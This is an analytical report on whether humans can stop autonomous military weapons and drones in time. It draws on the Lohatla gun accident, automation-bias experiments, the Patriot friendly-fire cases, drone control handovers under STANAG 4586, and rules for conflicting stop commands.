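
### Nine deaths at Lohatla

Operators did not have even a few seconds to intervene at the South African Army's Combat Training Centre at Lohatla on 12 October 2007. During an exercise called Seboka, an air defence battery was firing eight twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft guns at ground targets between 1,500 and 2,000 metres away. The guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, each with a crew of four. It was the battery's first day with live ammunition.

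The guns had an electric mode, in which a computer kept the moving barrels inside preset boundaries. That day they were in manual mode, and the crews aimed each gun and clamped its barrels in position. The accident is therefore weak evidence about autonomy, but it does show how fast a weapon can harm people.

The gun at the far right of the row stopped firing. Technicians repaired it while the other guns kept firing, which the defence minister called a normal drill. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and fired along the row, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

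The length of the burst is uncertain. *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the published text of the minister's statement, says that one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots "in under a second". *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007), a report of his speech, gives the same number of shots in one-eighth of a second. Three months later, *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported eight shells in two seconds.

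The gun could not have fired 15 to 20 shots in one-eighth of a second. That would require at least 120 rounds a second from a single barrel, and guns of this family fire about nine. At that rate, 15 to 20 shots take between one and a half and two seconds, and eight shots take a little under one. The counts and durations fit better if swapped, so somebody may have mixed them up, though no account confirms this.

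In any of these accounts, nobody could have called a cease-fire in time. Even if a soldier had noticed the swing and shouted immediately, the gunner would still have needed to hear, understand and let go. The nearest crew was 20 metres away, a distance that a 35 mm shell covers in about a fiftieth of a second. Captain Mpele, an experienced safety officer, was on duty but had no realistic way to intervene once the gun began to swing.

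### The board's finding and the dispute

In a January 2008 report, a board of inquiry led by a retired major general, Johan Jooste, concluded that a connection in gun 124 had broken between the lever that selects the hand-operated drive and the gearbox that turns the gun. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that a pin had already failed on a gun of the same type in another country, and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

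The army had 48 of these guns, and the board found sheared pins in ten. If all ten pins had sheared before the accident, eight guns picked at random would have had an 87% chance of including at least one with a sheared pin. An inspection would probably have exposed the problem, but the manufacturer had not supplied the required maintenance information. The army withdrew the guns, and the board recommended inspecting, redesigning and retesting them before the army accepted them back.

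Engelbrecht reported that the armed forces and the police both attributed the accident to mechanical error and ruled out human negligence and a software glitch. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, disagreed about negligence. He said his information suggested the guns lacked their end-stops, which keep a gun from turning outside a set arc. According to Young, the end-stops would also have disconnected the gun's electrical and hydraulic systems.

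The board and Young were partly answering different questions. A broken connection can explain why the gun swung, while a missing end-stop would explain why it kept turning until it faced the other crews. Young was an outsider with incomplete information, so his claim doesn't establish that the end-stops were missing, but the broken part doesn't disprove it either. If they were missing, someone either decided to fire without them or failed to check, and the finding of no negligence would be hard to defend.

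### Dangers too quick for a human stop

To decide whether to rely on a human stop, a planner can compare the warning time, from the first visible sign of danger to the harm, with everything in the formula's brackets plus the time the machine needs to stop or turn. If the warning time is shorter, a stop button may still limit further harm, but it won't protect the first person in the way.

A gun that swings towards people while firing fails this test at any distance within its range. So does a jet drone that malfunctions two miles from a ship, and flight termination would have to happen in the same short time. Slow machines also fail when people are close enough. A ground vehicle that swerves at a soldier ten metres away will reach him in two seconds, before the alert operator in the example has decided what to do.

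When a danger develops too quickly for an operator to respond, the protection has to be in place beforehand. On a gun, it can be an end-stop that blocks the swing, or an interlock that cuts the firing circuit whenever the barrels leave a safe arc. The two work best together, because a broken pin can disable control of the gun's movement without affecting the firing circuit. Crews also have to inspect them, because a barrier can break without anyone noticing, as the pins at Lohatla did.

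For a target drone, planners can aim to one side of the ship so that a failed turn ends in a miss. If the drone might stray by two degrees over a ten-kilometre run, it could end up 350 metres off course, so its planned path should miss the ship by well over that distance. This makes the exercise less realistic, and the crew learns less about facing a missile that comes straight at it. If the run has to be head-on, planners can set the turn ten kilometres from the ship, which gives a slow operator enough time on the earlier assumptions. That only works if the drone obeys a second command after ignoring the first, so the ship would still need permission to fire and a script that specifies when.

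Letting the ship's gun fire without waiting for an officer would remove the human delay, but also the person who might recognise a friendly aircraft. If crewed planes are nearby, range staff may prefer to move the drone's path instead.

People can prevent even the quickest accidents if they act before the dangerous part begins. At Lohatla, while technicians were working on the gun and it was not firing, the safety officer could have halted the whole row of guns, moved the other crews out of the line of fire, and ordered that the repaired gun be turned by hand with its magazines empty.

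## Whether supervisors notice and intervene

Even when a danger develops slowly enough for a person to stop the machine, a supervisor with a working stop button sometimes does nothing. Their attention may have drifted, they may trust the machine more than their own doubts, or they may be mistaken about what it is set to do.

### Why a working control goes unused

Watching for a rare event is tiring, and people soon get worse at it. The psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem for Britain's Royal Air Force, had people watch a pointer step round a dial for two hours and report occasional double steps. In 1948 he reported that they missed noticeably more of these after the first half hour. An operator supervising a drone boat on a long transit has a similar job. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) quotes an American general who asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and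 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on air defence systems for more than 35 years, adds that people who have stopped controlling a system directly are slower to spot a problem and take over.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice from the machine. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Failing to press a stop button is usually an error of omission, since the screen shows no warning and the operator assumes all is well.

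Deferring to a machine that is usually right can seem sensible even when the operator should stop it. Suppose a drone boat develops a dangerous fault in one run out of 500. The operator always feels uneasy when it does, but also feels uneasy in 5% of runs without a fault, perhaps because the boat took a wave oddly. Only about one uneasy run in 26 then involves a real fault (1 against 0.05 × 499, or about 25). After a season of this, the operator has learned to wait and see. Past runs that ended safely may have produced the "false confidence" that Admiral Harris described after the USS Chancellorsville accident. The operator in this invented example should still stop the boat all 26 times, because a needless stop in an exercise does so little harm.

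People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite a combat case from 1988, in which the crew of USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system. Teaching operators simply to distrust machines could therefore replace one kind of error with another.

Mode confusion is believing a machine is in one mode when it is in another. Even an alert operator who thinks a boat is holding position, when it has only paused between waypoints, may wave a rescue crew towards it. Mode confusion is especially dangerous with a weapon whose operator is in the loop in one mode and on the loop in another.

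### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

1. Participants learned which features distinguished the two kinds of aircraft, then did five practice rounds with feedback.
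2. In ten further rounds they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft, with some of its features partly or wholly hidden.
3. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser as extensively tested and trained, or as still undergoing testing.
4. They could keep their first answer or change it. The researchers chose at random whether the suggestion was correct.

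People with a moderate background in AI, measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience using it, were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated a 25% chance of switching for this group, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding. People who were better at the task also relied less on the AI. Those with perfect practice scores switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

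The curve measures how much people relied on the AI, which is not quite the same as bias. Some suggestions were correct, so some of the switches were improvements. Few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

The participants did not have to be trained operators. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for military personnel because there is no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. Their later work with other participants casts doubt on that.

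### Cadets at West Point

In the best recent experiment on overriding military AI advice, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy did the same task in May 2025 as participants in the earlier 2022 survey. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 of those participants who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the survey participants 52%, so the two groups differed before anyone received advice.

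In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer by eye. The cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could have made this error. The researchers' model estimates that when the AI was wrong, the cadets switched in about 8% of rounds and the public in about 18%, which is a more useful measure of how often bad advice succeeds.

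Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this is probably a poor measure of distrust. The AI was right in only about half the rounds, so a 45% rate would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct suggestions. The study counted someone as following advice only if they switched to match it, and its totals are about what one would expect if they included every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the person and the AI already agreed. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and whom the AI then confirmed would count as having rejected the advice.

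Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when it was still being tested. The researchers treat this as a sign of well-judged trust, which it would be outside the laboratory if the testing was real. But in the experiment the description was no guide to whether the advice was correct, and cadets still gave it weight. A manufacturer's assurance that its boat is thoroughly tested might similarly make an operator slower to stop the boat, whether or not the assurance is justified.

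The cadets had military training but were not trained operators of a weapon or vehicle. They were volunteers, 45% of those invited. The public had also become more familiar with AI in the three years between the surveys. The experiment tested only errors of commission. Every participant who received advice was asked to reconsider, whereas an operator who has to stop a machine may get no prompt. The cadets' low error rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they would have pressed a stop button without being asked.

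### Sixteen missiles for one person

Workload bears more directly on who notices a problem. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel. Each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles on a simulated console. The missiles could largely fly themselves, but participants had to redirect missiles to urgent new targets while doing other tasks.

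With 16 missiles, people performed significantly worse on three measures and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance starts to fall seriously once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

These participants most resembled real operators, but redirecting a missile is a different task from recognising that one has gone wrong. The limit of between 12 and 16 missiles is also specific to that console and those missiles. A crew can use the 70% figure to make a rough estimate of how many of its own machines one operator can supervise. If each boat needs 30 seconds of attention every five minutes, it takes up 10% of the operator's time, so seven boats reach the threshold.

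Even an operator with time to spare can look at only one boat at a time. If she looks at each for five seconds, she returns to each one every ten seconds when she has two boats and every minute when she has twelve. A boat travelling at 22 knots covers 680 metres in that minute. An alarm can direct her attention to the right boat sooner, but only if the software detects the danger.

### The Patriot cases

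In combat, operators of the US Army's Patriot air defence system failed to stop it from attacking friendly aircraft. Patriot fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it.

According to Hawley, the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is harder to tell what an object is and whose it is. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and Hawley says the Army was too pleased with the result. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the hazards of automating air defence, but it made little impression.

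Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, killing three aircrew. These were two of the 11 Patriot engagements in the campaign. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.

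Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley describes how the second shootdown happened under this arrangement:

1. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare to fire.
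3. The batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor's own seeker looked for a ballistic missile that did not exist, and found the F-18.

The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, which is a clear example of mode confusion. The commanders' safeguard depended on the launchers staying on standby. His order took them off standby, and he did not realise that he had authorised a shot.

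An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the director for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and accused the board of hindsight bias. An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, but the crew had no clear reason to do so, because as far as they knew they had fired at an incoming missile.

### What the reviews concluded about training

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, blamed a chain of failures and warned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes. It found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The board reasoned that Patriot batteries could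 have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At a rate of one dangerous mistake per million observations, two million observations would produce two such mistakes.

The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had also performed badly. The board noted that this had already happened in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it.

According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers' training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had weakened. Similarly, a drone-boat operator who practises only on a target hulk could lose the habit of watching nearby fishing boats.

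Hawley criticised "rote drills", in which crews learned to carry out set procedures correctly instead of questioning the system's output. He also blamed short courses and the Army's habit of moving people to other jobs before they became expert. In his view, having someone at the console is not enough for control, and a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

Hawley's warnings had gone unheeded, so he had a stake in showing that the disaster was predictable. The Defense Science Board and the Army briefing nonetheless support his main point about training, though they give less support to his pessimism about supervision. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. Hawley also wanted better training, but he said that expecting people to supervise a complex automated system reliably was in many respects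 "an unreasonable performance expectation."

Hawley's doubts are strongest for a crew with seconds to decide whether a radar track is real. In an exercise, planners can slow the machine down, clear the area or cancel the run, so they can ask less of the supervisor. His doubts about long watches apply better to exercises, because quiet periods are as dull there as in a war.

### The rowing boat in Baltimore

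In August 2024, an autonomous boat being tested in Baltimore collided with a rowing boat. In its January 2026 findings, the US Coast Guard cited inattentive observers, a reduced crew, departures from the test plan and a disabled anti-collision system.

These failings are much more serious together than separately. Suppose, for illustration, that an anti-collision system avoids 90% of the boats it meets, and an attentive crew independently catches 90% of the rest. One encounter in 100 then goes wrong. With the system off, one in ten does. If the crew is also smaller and distracted, and catches only half, one in two does. A team that switches off a protective system should therefore add observers for that run, or at least not remove any.

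The people in the other boat may be unable to compensate, because rowers usually face backwards and can easily miss something approaching from ahead.

Engineers can have good reasons to switch off a safety function in a test, such as studying another function by itself. But whoever approved the plan accepted the risk assuming that a certain number of people would be watching and that certain equipment would be working. A simple precaution is to forbid a launch after any departure from the plan until that person agrees to the change.

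The findings are better evidence about exercises than the Patriot cases are, because the boat was being tested in peacetime. But they come from only one accident, and a list of failings doesn't show which corrections would have been enough to prevent it.

### Clearer displays

A display can reduce mode confusion by showing what the machine will do if nobody acts. For example, "Will fire unless stopped" is harder to misread than "automatic". The person giving orders needs the same information as the person at the console. In the F-18 case, the director was at battalion headquarters and needed to know the modes of the batteries below him.

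In January 1992, a civilian Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the pilots might have meant to select a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but, in the wrong mode, selected a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. The two settings looked almost the same on the panel. Airbus later changed the display to show the rate of descent as four digits.

The evidence for clear displays comes mostly from accidents like these. It is good evidence that a confusing display can contribute to a disaster, but it doesn't measure how many more operators would stop a machine in time with a clear one. A display also helps only if someone looks at it, so crews should say the mode aloud before each run and whenever it changes.

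### Drills with injected faults

In a stop drill, range staff secretly introduce a fault, such as a frozen position report or a boat that ignores its planned turn, and record how long the operator takes to stop the machine. Someone who knows about the fault stands by with a separate stop control. The drill differs from the fake "knock it off" calls that the US Air Force forbids, because the operator makes a real stop in response to a fault the staff have faked.

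Frequent drills make an operator's unease a more reliable sign of a fault. In the earlier example, one run in 500 had a real fault, and only one in 26 of the runs that made the operator uneasy involved anything dangerous. If staff inject a fault into 25 of those 500 runs, about half of the runs that make the operator uneasy will involve a fault, real or injected, which gives the operator a good reason to act on the feeling.

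J. Elin Bahner and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), with 24 people running a simulated process plant. Participants who had experienced rare failures of the automated aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. The experiment was small and involved diagnosing faults in a plant rather than stopping a vehicle.

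Experience with Patriot suggests that the faults need to vary, because crews that practise only the last accident may not learn to recognise others. After 2003 the Army added similar incidents to its training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that the same kinds of mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

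### Minimum crews

The Baltimore findings clearly support setting a minimum crew and cancelling the run if someone is missing, but adding people does not reliably make a crew more attentive. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation failed to flag and to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events.

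Two crew members may each assume the other is watching, or both may look at the same screen. A second observer is therefore more useful with a different job and view. One person could watch the boat's cameras while another scans the water from a chase boat, with both able to order a stop. Short shifts should also help, because Mackworth's volunteers quickly began to miss signals. A two-person crew meets the minimum but provides little protection if one member is in the tenth hour of duty.

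### Limits on machines per person

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists an imbalanced ratio of robots to people among the developments that give machines more freedom to act under stress. However, a single ratio for every exercise would be hard to defend, because three fast boats converging on a hulk may need more attention than ten slow ones patrolling an empty area, and because the Navy experiment tested only one kind of console.

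Exercise staff can use the stop drills to find how many of their own machines one operator can supervise. They give an operator two boats, inject a fault into one and time the response, then repeat with four and with eight. The limit is the largest number at which the operator still stops the faulty boat within the separation distance the planners allowed. They should run some of these trials late in a shift, since a limit measured on fresh operators will be too high.

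The limit can also change during a run. One person might supervise eight boats in transit, then hand seven of them to colleagues before the eighth begins its attack. The supervisor can then give the attacking boat full attention, but during each handover, two people may think they control the same boat, or nobody may think so.

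## When two controllers send conflicting commands

An operator ashore may share control of a drone with an operator on a ship, a contractor with a laptop and a range safety officer with a stop button. If two of them send different commands within a second of each other, the software has to obey one, combine them or ignore both. If nobody chooses a rule for this before the exercise, the crew learns during it which rule the programmers wrote.

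Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty instruments for governing AI and found none with a complete account of how to coordinate an interruption. Armed forces do have a detailed standard for who controls a drone at a given moment, which is one part of the problem.

### How one station hands a drone to another

NATO's STANAG 4586 defines the messages between control stations and drones, so that one country's station can fly another country's aircraft. The details below come from a draft of the third edition, and some may have changed in the later edition (NATO, 2017). The standard covers only aircraft, but the same questions apply to boats and ground vehicles.

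A piece of software called the vehicle specific module translates standard messages into commands that a particular aircraft understands. It can run on the aircraft, on the ground or partly on each. The module also decides which station has control. A planned handover can go like this:

1. The first station sends a message relinquishing control.
2. The second station sends a request. It identifies the aircraft, asks either to monitor or to control, and specifies the aircraft itself or one of its payloads.
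3. The module checks whether another station still controls that part. If so, it refuses.
4. Otherwise it replies, repeating the request and stating what access it has granted.
5. If the aircraft has only one directional antenna, the stations also have to move the data link across. The request can tell the module to wait for a separate message about this.

The new operator may still be unable to steer after the reply in step 4, because a module on the ground can accept a station before any aircraft is connected to the module. The module then reports a tail number of zero. The new operator should look for a real tail number, then send a small, harmless command, such as a five-degree turn, and check that the aircraft carries it out. The first operator should stay at the console until it does.

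A station can also take control without waiting for the other to release it, by marking its request as an override. The module then transfers control unless the station in control is also asserting an override. The request has no field for the sender's rank or reasons. If an operator took a drone by override in the morning and the console has asserted it ever since, a range safety officer who tries to override that afternoon will fail. Exercise staff can prevent this by forbidding operators to leave an override on and by testing the safety officer's override before each flight.

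The draft also allows up to five seconds for an override, with two for the request, two for the reply and one for the steering command. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 250 metres in that time. The command to terminate a flight has a limit of half a second, but the station must send it twice, first to arm the system and then to execute, and it needs an authorised connection before it can send either. A safety officer without one would have to obtain it first, which is a good reason to have a flight termination system with its own radio.

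### When a handover fails halfway

Suppose each message has an independent 5% chance of being lost, and one station tries to override another. In 5% of attempts, the request never arrives and nothing changes. In another 4.75% (0.95 × 0.05), the module grants control but the reply is lost. The new station can then steer the vehicle, but its operator doesn't know this, and the old station no longer can.

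Extra confirmations reduce the uncertainty but can't remove it, because whoever sends the last message never knows whether it arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem. Under the standard, only the module can assign control, so two stations can't both steer the same aircraft, but there can still be times when neither station is steering. To fix this, the new station can repeat its request, which does no harm if the module has already granted it. The standard also lets stations monitor replies meant for others, so the old station may see that it has lost control and can tell the new one by voice.

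Moving a directional antenna is riskier. If the aircraft turns its antenna towards a station that then fails to pick up the signal, neither station has a link, and the aircraft follows the lost-link plan its crew loaded before the flight. The draft includes a fallback setting for the data link, with a timeout that crews can adjust in steps of ten seconds or set to zero to switch the fallback off. Even with a ten-second timeout, a drone at 50 metres per second flies half a kilometre before the fallback begins, so a handover should take place over an empty part of the range and well before any attack.

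An aircraft can also crash after control passes to the intended console. In April 2006 a Predator B belonging to US Customs and Border Protection, a civilian agency, crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The pilot's console had locked up, so he switched control to the one beside it, which a colleague had been using to work the camera. Each console had a lever that adjusted the camera's iris when the console was used for the camera, but controlled the fuel when it was used to fly the aircraft. The lever on the colleague's console was in the position that cut off the fuel, so the engine stopped after the switch. The NTSB found that the pilot had not followed the checklist, which required him to match the controls on the two consoles before switching.

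Still, a second station is worth having. The crew of the Fire Scout that strayed towards Washington in 2010 regained contact by switching to another station.

### Control of the aircraft and control of the weapon

STANAG 4586 treats control of a drone and control of its payload, such as a camera, radar or weapon, as separate permissions. One station can therefore fly the drone while another aims its camera and a third controls its weapons, but two stations can't control the same payload at once.

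The station that flies the aircraft can take control of a payload from whoever has it, but a payload operator can't take control of the aircraft. This makes sense when the pilot has the better view of the situation. However, the camera operator may be the first to see people near the target, and can then withhold the weapon or point the camera elsewhere but can't turn the aircraft away.

A stop order therefore has to specify whether it applies to the drone's flight, its weapon, or both. If the pilot orders the drone to circle, the weapon may stay armed, and if the weapons operator makes the weapon safe, the drone keeps flying towards the target. To stop both, an exercise director has to make sure that both stations act or that one station has both permissions. The pilot can obtain the second permission by claiming the weapon, but doing so during an engagement is a bad idea. If the payload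 includes a laser guiding a missile in flight, changing controllers could move the beam.

The operator at one console may steer an explosive boat away while the operator at another disarms the charge, so the crew of a recovery boat needs to hear from both operators.

### Rules for conflicting commands

STANAG 4586 mostly avoids conflict by letting one station at a time control each part of the drone. Designers who let several stations send commands to the same part need a rule for when they disagree. There are five obvious candidates:

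| Rule | One station sends "stop", another "continue" | How the rule tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Latest command wins | The machine obeys whichever came last | Dangerously |
| Highest rank wins | The machine obeys the senior station | Dangerously |
| Designated controller wins | The machine obeys one named station | Dangerously |
| Any stop wins | The machine stops | By stopping too often |
| Agreement needed to continue | The machine stops | By stopping more often still |

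"Latest command wins" is easy to program, and a programmer who never considers conflict may produce it by default. But many consoles send steering commands continuously. If one does so five times a second, a stop from another console lasts at most a fifth of a second before the next steering command cancels it. "Latest" is also ambiguous, because messages can arrive in a different order than they were sent. If the software goes by the time stamped on each message instead, a stop from a console whose clock is three seconds behind may look older than the command it was meant to cancel, and the machine will discard it.

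Letting the highest rank win matches military habit, but the most senior person is often the furthest from the machine and may be looking at outdated information. A designated controller is usually closer, and everyone knows whose commands count. Obeying only that controller suits steering, since a boat can follow only one course at a time. It is a poor rule for stopping the boat, because the designated controller may have missed the danger or be sitting at a frozen console.

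If a stop command from any station overrides the others, one mistaken observer can spoil a run, but a station that sends nothing has no effect. A stricter rule halts the machine unless every station keeps sending its consent, so a broken radio also halts it. If three stations each independently lose their connection in 2% of runs, almost 6% of runs halt for that reason alone (1 − 0.98^3).

Neither of the cautious rules settles a conflict between two commands that are both meant to prevent harm. One person may cut a boat's engine while another is trying to steer it out of a trawler's path. If any stop command takes priority, the engine shuts off and the boat drifts in front of the trawler. Planners can reduce this risk by letting every station order a mild stop, such as slowing down and holding position, but allowing only the safety officer to cut the engine.

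For most exercises, combining rules works better than relying on any single one. One designated station steers, any station on an agreed list can stop the machine, and after a stop the machine ignores all movement commands until someone authorized to restart it releases it. This extends the factory rule that an emergency stop overrides everything else. Crews can test the arrangement in a few minutes by steering continuously from one console while someone sends a stop from another. They can then repeat the test with one console's clock set wrong.

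### Three observers and one stop button

Requiring more people to agree to a stop reduces needless stops but makes missed dangers more likely. Suppose three observers watch each run and judge independently. Each spots a real danger with probability 0.8 and raises a false alarm in a safe run with probability 0.05.

| Who can stop the run | Dangers missed | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one observer | 0.2^3 = 0.8% | 1 − 0.95^3 = 14.3% |
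| Any two of the three | 1 − (0.8^3 + 3 × 0.8^2 × 0.2) = 10.4% | 0.05^3 + 3 × 0.05^2 × 0.95 = 0.7% |
| All three together | 1 − 0.8^3 = 48.8% | 0.05^3 = about 0.01% |

If any one of the three observers can stop the run, a danger goes unstopped only when all three miss it, but a single false alarm stops a safe run. The majority figures are the chance that all three respond plus the chance that exactly two do, which can happen in three ways. Requiring all three to agree before stopping the run is worse for safety than relying on a single observer, who would miss 20% of dangers.

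The best rule depends on how common real danger is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If ten of 1,000 runs are dangerous, moving from "any one" to a majority avoids about 134 needless stops but lets roughly one more danger through. "Any one" is therefore better if a missed danger is worse than about 140 needless stops. At ten minutes each, 140 stops take less than 24 hours of exercise time, which is a small loss if the danger could kill somebody. If only one run in 1,000 is dangerous, the threshold rises to about 1,400 stops. If each stop destroys an expensive aircraft, even 140 stops would be a heavy loss.

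All of this assumes that the observers judge independently. Observers who share a screen will all miss any danger it fails to show. Suppose the screen fails to show the danger in 15% of dangerous runs, perhaps because the picture has frozen, and each observer spots about 94% of the dangers it does show. Each still catches 80% overall, as before, but if any one can stop the run, the three together now miss 15% of dangers instead of 0.8%. A shared commander can have a similar effect, because a remark that the run is going well may make all three slower to object. If the three always judge alike, every voting rule gives the same result as a single observer, missing 20% of dangers and stopping 5% of safe runs.

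The calculation also assumes that whoever spots a danger presses the button. Perez recounts a civilian case from February 2026, when a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts station and the steps trapped him. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use. He died ten days later. If each of the three observers acted on only half the dangers they spotted, all three would fail to stop the run in 21.6% of dangerous cases (0.6^3), even under the most permissive rule.

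### The survey boat and the lobster boat

A civilian incident shows how two stations can interfere with each other while both are trying to prevent an accident. In autumn 2024, the University of New Hampshire and NOAA ran two uncrewed survey boats simultaneously for the first time. A March 2025 presentation to a NOAA advisory panel described an encounter with a working lobster boat, on a slide titled "One Pilot, Two or Three? And who has control?"

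The control centre had switched off the survey boat's obstacle avoidance so that the boat would hold its survey line. An operator was steering clear of lobster-pot floats by eye while also keeping the log, guiding a co-pilot and dealing with the surveyors. A second station, about a kilometre from the survey boat, warned of a lobster boat. The control centre's staff were still discussing whether to switch on obstacle avoidance or cut the line short, and did not answer immediately. The second station then switched on obstacle avoidance on its own initiative, at about the moment the survey boat finished its line. This caused more confusion, and the control centre took manual control and steered the survey boat to a safe distance.

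The slide gives a distance of about 50 metres, though it isn't clear whether that was to the lobster boat or to the end of the line. The two survey boats averaged six to seven knots while surveying, so they would have covered 50 metres in about 15 seconds.

The brief account doesn't explain the confusion, but timing is one likely reason. A boat that has finished a line is due to turn anyway, so the operators may have been unable to tell whether a turn came from the survey plan, the avoidance software or a colleague. It was also hard to predict what the second station's command would do. A stop would have been easier to recognise, because a boat that slows in mid-survey has obviously received one. For an exercise, a sensible rule would let a second station stop the boat but not change its mode, and require whoever sends the stop to announce it on the radio.

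A related case occurred in combat in 2003, when the order to ready the Patriot launchers led to the loss of the F-18. In both cases, someone gave a reasonable command without knowing how it would interact with what the machine and the other station were already doing.

### Two people to start, one to stop

A two-person rule requires two people to act before something can happen. The best-known example protects nuclear weapons. To launch an American Minuteman missile, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

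The two-person rule suits the start of an attack because nothing happens if either person hesitates, disagrees or is absent. As with a restart that two people must approve, one person can't start an attack alone, whether by mistake or to cause harm. The rule causes some delay and an occasional cancelled run, which is usually acceptable in an exercise.

Requiring both controllers to agree before stopping a machine is less safe than letting either one stop it, because the machine keeps moving while they confer. A drone boat at 22 knots travels another 79 metres if the second person takes seven seconds to answer. The requirement also makes them miss more dangers. If each controller spots a danger with probability 0.8, they miss 36% of dangers (1 − 0.8^2) when both must agree and 4% when either can stop the machine alone.

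The case for a second opinion is stronger when the stop can't be undone. If a large drone has wandered off course over empty sea and has fuel for another hour, the safety officer loses little by asking a colleague before destroying it. If it is heading for a town, one person has to be able to act alone. The separate "arm" and "execute" commands for flight termination guard against accidental activation, but the same officer can send both, so they aren't a two-person rule and don't protect against a bad decision.

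Letting many people halt the system also gives an intruder more consoles to capture. In combat, an enemy who could send one false stop command might halt a whole attack. Checking that each command comes from an authorised station reduces that risk without making a genuine observer wait for a second person to confirm the stop.

Planners can combine the two ideas for the most dangerous part of a run. Two people, preferably watching different views, would each hold down a switch while an explosive boat makes its final approach. The boat would break off if either person let go or either connection failed. The final approach lasts only a few minutes, so this would cause few needless stops.

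## When people disagree about whether to continue

A rule for conflicting commands determines which one a machine obeys, but not whether the run should continue. People watching the same drone boat can disagree about that in good faith, and they also have different things to lose.

### What each side has at stake

The range safety officer is there to look for hazards and gains nothing if a risky run ends well. The commander is thinking of sailors who may not get another live run before they deploy. The engineers need data, and their company needs a success to show its customer. The programme office, which buys the machine and has to account for the money, has a deadline to meet.

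Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an excerpt from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes how "the pressure was building" in June 2025 as Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of drones, tested drone boats less than two months before its deadline. Replicator delivered hundreds of drones by the deadline, far short of its original goal. Haste can also hide risks. A newsletter from the Naval Postgraduate School (2025) reports that a largely positive review of the Space Development Agency, which buys military satellites, found an "operational speed (at all costs) mentality" that could leave risks "undetected or misunderstood".

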